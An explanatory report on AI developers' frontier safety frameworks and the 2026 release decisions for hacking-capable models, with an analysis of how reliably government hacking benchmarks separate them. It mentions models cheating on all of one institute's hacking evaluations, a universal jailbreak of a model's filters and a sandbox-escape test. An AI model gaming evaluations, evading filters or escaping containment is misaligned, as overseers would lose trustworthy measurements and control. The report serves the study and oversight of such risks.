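# Should dangerous-capability test results decide AI releases, and why are models with similar scores treated differently?

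## How a test result is meant to lead to a release restriction

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, chiefly hacking and making biological or chemical weapons. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers run many of them, and government institutes and outside specialists run others. Most large developers have also published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day), in which they explain how they will decide whether to release a model, limit it or hold it back if it scores too high.

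The frameworks are recent. In December 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document" on catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised to write such frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so and six that had not.

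Companies follow much the same sequence. A developer identifies an ability that worries it and works out how that ability could lead to a disaster. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of the ability at which it says it will require stronger protection, and tests new models against it. If a result reaches the threshold, or comes so close that the developer cannot be confident the model is below it, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that read the traffic and block dangerous exchanges), check users' identities and protect the model itself from theft. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned release. A high score therefore decides little on its own, but the release has to wait until the safeguards have been added and judged good enough.

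### Forms of release

A company can decide not to release a model publicly. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company may still use an unreleased model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists "internal deployment" as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own tests and monitoring.

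Under restricted access, only vetted organisations or people get the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber this way in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model went to a small group of customers who do authorised security work, such as breaking into systems with the owners' permission.

In a public release with safeguards, everyone can use the model, but refusals and filters limit what it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. One model can combine two forms of release. OpenAI released Astra's ordinary functions to the public but gave its advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers, as it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

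Many models are also available through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can still watch and block what passes through. The controls can differ from those in the chat product. When Astra's monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task stops.

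When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can run the model, retrain it and strip out its refusals. Filters on the developer's servers no longer help, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) therefore calls for harsher testing of a model whose weights the company intends to publish, including retraining it as a hostile user might. Publishing the weights of a model already in use also triggers a reassessment.

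### Capability, residual risk and marginal risk

Arguments about releases often confuse capability, residual risk and marginal risk, although the two risks can change while a model's test score stays the same. Suppose a model breaks into a typical office network in eight out of ten test runs. That is its capability. The developer then adds filters and identity checks, and testers posing as criminals get a working attack out of the model once in five hundred tries. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is the residual risk. Now suppose a rival's open-weight model, which is free to download, also succeeds eight times out of ten. A criminal who can use the rival's model gains almost nothing from the new release, so the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what people can already do, is close to zero.

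Two companies whose models get the same score can therefore make different release decisions without either misreading the test. Their safeguards may differ in strength, or they may disagree about what is already available.

OpenAI uses all three quantities. Its testers measure capability at the strongest settings on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the company treats even that result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its advisers then assess the residual risk with safeguards in place. A special clause covers marginal risk. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, it may lower its own requirements. It must then say so publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

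By contrast, the capability thresholds have a fixed baseline, at least in biology, where OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The existence of strong rival models therefore cannot bring a new model back under the threshold, though it can loosen the safeguards that the threshold requires.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

Under OpenAI's first framework, Fortune (2025) reported, the company would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium grades and kept two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The thresholds concern harm on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches High if it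 significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it introduces a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is rated Critical if, using tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the defenders don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

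A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical one needs them during development too.

The written trigger for a restriction is a described ability, and test scores help show whether a model has it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached that level and end the assessment. If they are above, the group can accept that the model has reached it or ask for deeper work, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. The group bases its determination on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

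OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for a fast, lighter chat model, shows how loosely test scores determine a model's classification. OpenAI ran three sets of hacking tests: capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must retrieve a hidden string of text; tests using known flaws in web applications; and a cyber range, a group of simulated networks in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI calls excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because none of the tests includes a properly defended target. It still treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model already in that class. On the cyber range, GPT-5.5 Instant completed 10 of 13 scenarios, GPT-5.4 Thinking 9 and the full GPT-5.5 12, so High is evidently a wide category.

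OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High capability in biology even though the model scored below the indicative threshold on one laboratory troubleshooting test. OpenAI had set that threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This kind of caution is common in biology.

Astra went through the whole process at the upper threshold. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. Because of that doubt, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical, based on automated benchmarks and on expert-led trials in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are strong evidence of the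 ability described in the definition, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and whether success against one browser and one operating system shows that is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but did not name a refusal rate that Astra had to reach.

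For Critical models, the 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the August 7 announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model. Some of Astra's training and testing had meanwhile continued under the new controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from the 2025 text whether the controls drawn up that month meet a Critical standard, and so whether continuing the work complied with the halt rule.

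### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, of May 2025, tied described levels of capability to numbered sets of protections, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). It too stated its requirements qualitatively. For instance, ASL-3 safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic access and resources could consistently extract information that would greatly increase their power to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had not yet written the standard for ASL-4, but it committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its protections fell short. Stelling and colleagues scored that commitment at 50%, which only three other companies matched.

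Version 3 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic describes it in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The new version drops the old pause pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

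The pledge was about development, and a company that keeps training can still decline to release what it has trained. But after the change, whether an alarming score leads to a pause may depend on how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, which no test of Claude measures. In version 2.2, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

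Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets Critical Capability Levels. Each marks a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the company defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". Stelling and colleagues credit it with the widest coverage of the twelve companies: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It sets one level for most risks, where OpenAI sets two. Its response is more exact for theft of the model than for misuse after release. For theft, it refers to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. For misuse, it lists measures that its response "may include". A described ability again triggers the response, and the company largely decides what that response is. Google DeepMind calls its levels for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, "exploratory and intended for illustration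 only".

### How precise the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, marking each criterion from 0 to 100%. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, for version 2.2 of its framework rather than the successor, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so an impossible standard alone doesn't explain the low marks.

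Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for stating capability thresholds as numbers. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help), with no statement of how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% on safeguards, and none had committed to anything like a maximum rate at which attackers may get past its protections. Nor did any company state the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards required at a threshold are enough.

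These marks grade written frameworks, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice. A framework can also score well with a precise threshold that is set at the wrong level. Scoring took judgement, though several researchers reviewed the marks and published their reasons. The finding about numbers still seems fairly reliable, because it takes little judgement to check whether a text contains a number.

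One case in the study suggests why companies might prefer to leave numbers out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. The wording may also matter in court, since a California law, SB-53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

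## Similar models, different releases: what the companies decided in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few dozen organisations. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on the same simulated attack on a company network. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos in three. Mythos was the first model to complete it.

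### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it. Staff got an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It was Anthropic's first such review. In testing, the model found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives these abilities as the main reason for limiting access. The same abilities that could help defenders find and repair flaws could help attackers just as much.

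On April 7, Anthropic launched a programme for defenders, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven others. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed use only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

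Anthropic based its case more on flaws in real software than on test scores. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It said the model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and wanted the owners of important software to fix it first. Axios reported on May 5 that Anthropic had estimated other developers were six to 18 months behind.

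Anthropic also said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous model in its Opus line. Mythos Preview had classifiers that monitored for hacking misuse, but they did not block anything because blocking would have interfered with the defenders' work. The main protection against misuse was therefore limiting access to a short list of users.

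### A separate judgement, outside the policy

Mythos Preview was the first model whose system card Anthropic wrote under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Under the policy, Anthropic assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly accelerates research. It concluded that the catastrophic risk remained low. For new weapons, it thought the risk would stay low even if it released Mythos to everyone. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking ability, which the card covers in a separate chapter, outside this assessment.

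The policy assessment did support a different protection. Anthropic could not be confident whether Mythos would significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry requests, with exemptions for approved users. Mythos would write exploits (code that turns a flaw into a working attack) for Glasswing partners, but the classifiers would block some of their biology questions.

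Users of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, disagreed about the footnote. The post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* took it as a sign that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter thought this too pessimistic and suggested Anthropic only meant that the danger was specific, rather than a result of excessive general intelligence. Both readings could be right. If the danger was specific to hacking, and the policy did not require a restriction for hacking, the public was relying on Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic used that discretion cautiously in April, but another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have published the same policy assessment and released the model.

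### GPT-5.5 at "High"

OpenAI did use its framework. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 23, 2026), it classed the model as High in cybersecurity but below Critical, as it had classed GPT-5.4 Thinking. The difference between High and Critical depended largely on whether the model could exploit zero-days in well-defended systems by itself, which OpenAI tested directly.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 research tools, a large amount of computing power and widely used, well-defended programs to attack, including browsers. The model did research for days at a time. It reproduced crashes, explained their causes and in some cases gained partial control over a program's memory or the order in which the program ran its instructions. But it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into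 something an attacker could use. The company took the result as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one.

OpenAI stated its conclusion more firmly than its tests justify. It wrote that GPT-5.5 "does not have the capability" that defines Critical, yet the same card describes all its evaluations as a lower bound, because longer runs or different tools might reveal more capability. The tests are good evidence that GPT-5.5 could not easily do what OpenAI asked of it, but they can't rule out that a patient attacker with better tools would get further.

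A High classification allows release once the company judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier also picked out conversations about hacking and sent them to a second model, which blocked the high-risk answers. For ordinary users, the blocked answers included help with large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and with chaining exploits together. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) noted that the new controls covered repeated misuse as well as individual requests. OpenAI released the model after its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

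OpenAI also saw benefits in broad access. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, companies and researchers can prove who they are and get a model that refuses less. OpenAI argues that this lets many more defenders use the technology, without the company having to decide centrally who is allowed to defend themselves. Anthropic had made something close to that decision when it chose the Glasswing partners.

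### GPT-5.5-Cyber

On May 7, OpenAI added a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, using a published flaw in a popular web framework as an example. When a user asks the ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, the system flags the conversation or the model offers a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. For that defender, GPT-5.5 still declines to run the exploit against a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so.

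OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. It did not intend the model to be significantly more capable, and warned that it might not do better on every test. OpenAI therefore released models of roughly equal ability in three different ways within one month. The releases differed in who the users were and what OpenAI would let them do, so capability scores could not have been used to tell them apart.

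Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* cited an unnamed source who thought GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos. By May, both companies were giving a model that would help with real attacks only to people they had vetted. But Anthropic had also withheld everything else Mythos could do, including ordinary programming, research and office work, while OpenAI sold those functions separately.

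### Explanations for the difference

Published test results support a real lead for Mythos over GPT-5.5 in general ability, but hardly any lead in hacking, the ability Anthropic gave as its reason for restricting Mythos. They therefore give only limited support to the simplest explanation for the different releases, which is that Mythos was more dangerous. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, compared the companies' results on the nine benchmarks they had in common, and Mythos appeared to lead on six. Mythos scored 77.8% on a set of hard programming tasks, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5, but on CyberGym, the only hacking benchmark among the nine, the scores were 83% and 81.8%. Buntz warned that the comparison was imprecise, partly because the companies had given their models different tools.

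The two models may still have differed in attacks on well-defended software, which most hacking benchmarks leave out. The evidence for this comes from the developers' own accounts. Anthropic reported that Mythos had written many working exploits on its own for the flaws it found, while OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had never done so against the hardened programs it tried. If both accounts are right, Mythos was closer to OpenAI's Critical level than GPT-5.5 was. But each company chose its own targets and tools, and neither card compares the two models. An outside tester also found that Mythos could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox (an isolated computer meant to contain it).

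The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that AISI had found the two models comparable and that OpenAI's was generally available. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user. If these comparisons are right, withholding Mythos prevented less harm than Anthropic supposed, because attackers had alternatives. But AISI had tested a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. The public version has the same underlying ability behind filters, so its usefulness to attackers depends on whether they can get past the filters.

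The second explanation is that OpenAI had safeguards ready and Anthropic did not. Both companies' accounts support this, since Anthropic said missing safeguards prevented a wider release and OpenAI said its safeguards allowed it to go ahead. Anthropic's next releases also fit this explanation. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. These were two configurations of one new model, the most capable Anthropic had ever trained, and the public one blocked high-risk work in hacking and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release. Because the new model was more capable than the one Anthropic had held back, lower ability cannot explain the decision to release it.

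Even if safeguards explain the different release decisions, OpenAI's filters may not have been good enough. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Anthropic may have wanted stronger protection than OpenAI did before releasing a model of this kind.

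Anthropic put most weight on giving defenders time. A delay is useful if defenders can repair software before rivals catch up. Anthropic had expected a lead of at least six months, but GPT-5.5 arrived in sixteen days. Defenders kept some of their head start because OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous functions. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced that about 150 organisations would join the programme's initial group of roughly 50. White House officials had pressed the company not to let more organisations in, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Axios cited, so the length of the restriction may reflect government pressure as well as Anthropic's own plan.

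A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to millions of people, or that the model cost too much to run. The high price is consistent with this, and selling to fifty organisations takes less capacity than selling to everyone. But Anthropic also promised $100 million of free use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at its own prices. If it was only short of capacity, it could also have opened the model to everyone at a price high enough to limit demand. These points don't rule out a shortage. Settling the question would require internal figures on capacity and running costs, which neither the system card nor the Glasswing announcement includes.

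The other suspicion is that Anthropic held Mythos back for publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power, and Anthropic got plenty of attention. Buntz, citing the New York Times, reported that the governor of the Bank of England had warned about the model and that the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access. He also recalled that in February 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought the precedent misleading because OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 out of general caution, without knowing what it could do, and it turned out to be harmless. He argued that the danger from Mythos was concrete, since a general release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain zero-day exploits for nearly all important software.

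Anthropic's claims were also easier to check than a vague warning. Developers had already fixed the software flaws it described in detail. For many of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let it prove what it had known in April. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, though it could have had a good reason to restrict the model and still have welcomed the publicity.

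Of these explanations, the difference in safeguards explains the most. It accounts for why Anthropic withheld all of Mythos while OpenAI withheld only some functions of GPT-5.5, and why Anthropic could release a stronger model in June. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 was already on the market by June, which reduced the additional risk from any new Anthropic release. The safeguards and the market changed together, so the release record doesn't show how much each mattered.

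### Astra and Fable 5.1

By September the companies' releases looked much more alike. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 as High because, it said, the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. On September 1 the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to the public without the advanced hacking functions.

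The browser and operating-system attacks that led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical resemble what Anthropic had described in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic kept all of Mythos from the public, although it had not placed the model over any threshold for hacking. Critical is OpenAI's highest category, but its framework allows the release of a Critical model if the company judges the safeguards strong enough, and OpenAI released most of Astra.

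On the same day OpenAI announced Astra's classification, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5.1 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as the same model with more permissive safeguards, and limited direct access to vetted people and organisations. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers could also use the model's abilities indirectly, through a product called Claude Security.

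OpenAI used one name for Astra and restricted some of its functions, while Anthropic gave the restricted and unrestricted versions of its model separate names. The effect was similar for most users, who could use a very capable model but not for advanced hacking, and Astra's Critical label did not make its release more cautious.

The later decisions followed the same pattern, with one exception. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access that security teams could apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The program was similar to the system OpenAI had run since the spring. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, also went only to vetted customers. The exception was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release to the public at all.

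The table lists the main decisions of the year, with the level each company stated for hacking.

| Model | Date (2026) | Stated level for hacking | Form of release | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | No policy threshold behind the restriction | Selected partners, for cybersecurity work only | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, and safeguards for wider use were not ready |
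| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | High | Public, with safeguards | Tests did not show Critical ability, and OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | Ability meant to be close to GPT-5.5's (High) | Limited preview for vetted defenders | Some authorised security work needs a model that refuses less |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | A "high-risk" domain | Fable public, with blocks; Mythos for trusted partners | The model's powerful capabilities called for two sets of safeguards |
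| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | A "high-risk, dual-use" domain | Fable public, with blocks; Mythos for vetted users | Same approach as for the earlier models of this class |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rated September 1, released from September 3 | Critical | Public, with advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers | OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk |
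| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Critical | Small group of vetted customers | Authorised security work |

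## Automated hacking tests and what they can separate

The view that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at hacking came mostly from automated tests. The best-known results of April and early May 2026 came from tests too small or too easy to separate two models of this strength. Some also came from an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. In harder tests published in May and June, Mythos was better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Its lead is probably real, but the size is uncertain.

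### What a model has to do

In a typical capture-the-flag task, the hidden string (the flag) sits on a machine that runs a faulty web application. The model can reach the application only over the network, so it has to find the fault and use it to run its own commands on the machine. A program then checks the string the model submits. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI has 95 tasks of this general kind and developed the advanced ones with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The lowest suits someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the highest suits specialists with at least ten years' experience.

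Exploit-building benchmarks give a model a known flaw in real software and measure how far it can get towards an attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the main ones. CyberGym contains 1,507 old flaws. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version. A crash is only the beginning of most attacks, so ExploitBench also tests later steps. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for up to 16 capabilities on the way to running code of the attacker's choice.

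The largest of these benchmarks, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to gain privileges it should not have and use them to read a protected flag. A second AI system reads the record of the run to check that the model exploited the assigned flaw and did not find an easier way in. Such checks are needed. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

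In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line program that caused an error only in a debugging version of V8. The model worked out how to make the normal version read memory outside its permitted area, then any part of the program's memory, and then made V8 run a helper program that revealed the flag. Wang and colleagues had switched off several defences that browsers normally have, and the attack failed when they switched them back on.

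Most comparisons of Mythos and GPT-5.5 rely on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without passwords. It has to explore, break into machines, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next and finally copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Nobody defends either network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

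### AISI's results for the two models

AISI's figures for Mythos and GPT-5.5 changed several times in about a month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave AISI's first results for Mythos in April. OpenAI's April 23 system card included early AISI results for GPT-5.5. AISI published its own comparison a week later, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added new range results in May.

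| Published (2026) | Model | Expert-level tasks | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, AISI on Mythos | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 73% | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| April 23, OpenAI's card | GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | Not completed |
| April 30, AISI's comparison | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| April 30, AISI's comparison | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
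| May, AISI's update | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| May, AISI's update | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos led on expert-level tasks in the figures available on April 23, but GPT-5.5 led a week later, when Mythos' score had fallen from 73% to 68.6%. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both reported the later comparison, but neither gives a reason for the fall. Anyone who ranked the models by these scores was relying on a gap smaller than that fall.

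### How much chance could explain

The expert-level score is an average over few tasks. All the percentages that AISI and OpenAI published for this level are consistent with 21 tasks and five attempts at each, or 105 attempts per model. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72 times, a difference of three attempts.

AISI's margins of error, as reproduced by the blog NovaKnown, were ±8.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and ±8.7 for Mythos. If the two results are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of 8.0² + 8.7², or 11.8 points. The gap is then 2.8 ± 11.8 points, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for either model.

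Even that margin may be too narrow. Researchers usually report a 95% margin, which is 1.96 times the standard error, but AISI's figures look like single standard errors. AISI's comparison and OpenAI's card both list GPT-5.4 at 52.4%, but AISI's margin is ±9.8 points and OpenAI's is ±19.2, which is 1.96 times as large. If AISI also reported single standard errors for the other models, the 95% margin on the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos is about ±23 points. By the same calculation, AISI's expert tasks could not clearly separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4, which scored 19 points lower.

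Assuming independence overstates the uncertainty in the gap between the models, because both attempted the same tasks. Comparing their results task by task would cancel out some of the luck in AISI's choice of tasks. But a gap of 2.8 points would still be too small to distinguish from chance unless the models' results on individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.99.

Chance could easily have produced the more impressive-looking gap in the range results. The later version of Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If both models really had the same success rate, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.37, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Against a rival with 3 successes in 10, a model would need 9 to get below the conventional limit of 0.05. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, AISI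 would have needed more than forty runs of each model for a good chance of detecting the difference.

Adding "Cooling Tower" strengthens the case for Mythos. Its later version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, while Epoch AI reports 0 of 10 for every other model. An exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. Regardless of how Mythos compares with GPT-5.5, these completions show that it can sometimes carry out the whole attack.

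### What the average number of steps adds

Counting only completed attacks gives a run that stops at step 31 the same score as one that stops at step 2. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps each model completed, which separates models that never finish. The first version of Mythos averaged 22 of 32 steps. The next best model in the April post, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

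The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 steps, the same as Mythos. Because Mythos finished three runs and GPT-5.5 two, the seven unfinished Mythos runs must have averaged about 18 steps and the eight unfinished GPT-5.5 runs about 19 or 20. The first version of Mythos finished slightly more often, while GPT-5.5 got slightly further when it failed. This supports the view that the two were close, using all twenty runs instead of only the five that finished.

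Averages can also correct a misleading completion count. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, as GPT-5.5 had in OpenAI's card. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, so its single success overstates how well it usually did.

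However, the steps are not equal units. They form a chain, so when a model gets stuck at one step, the test can't measure whether it could have done the later ones. On "Cooling Tower", for example, the first version of Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI adds that a model may get stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it has trouble keeping a long plan going. It treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges.

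### Saturated tests

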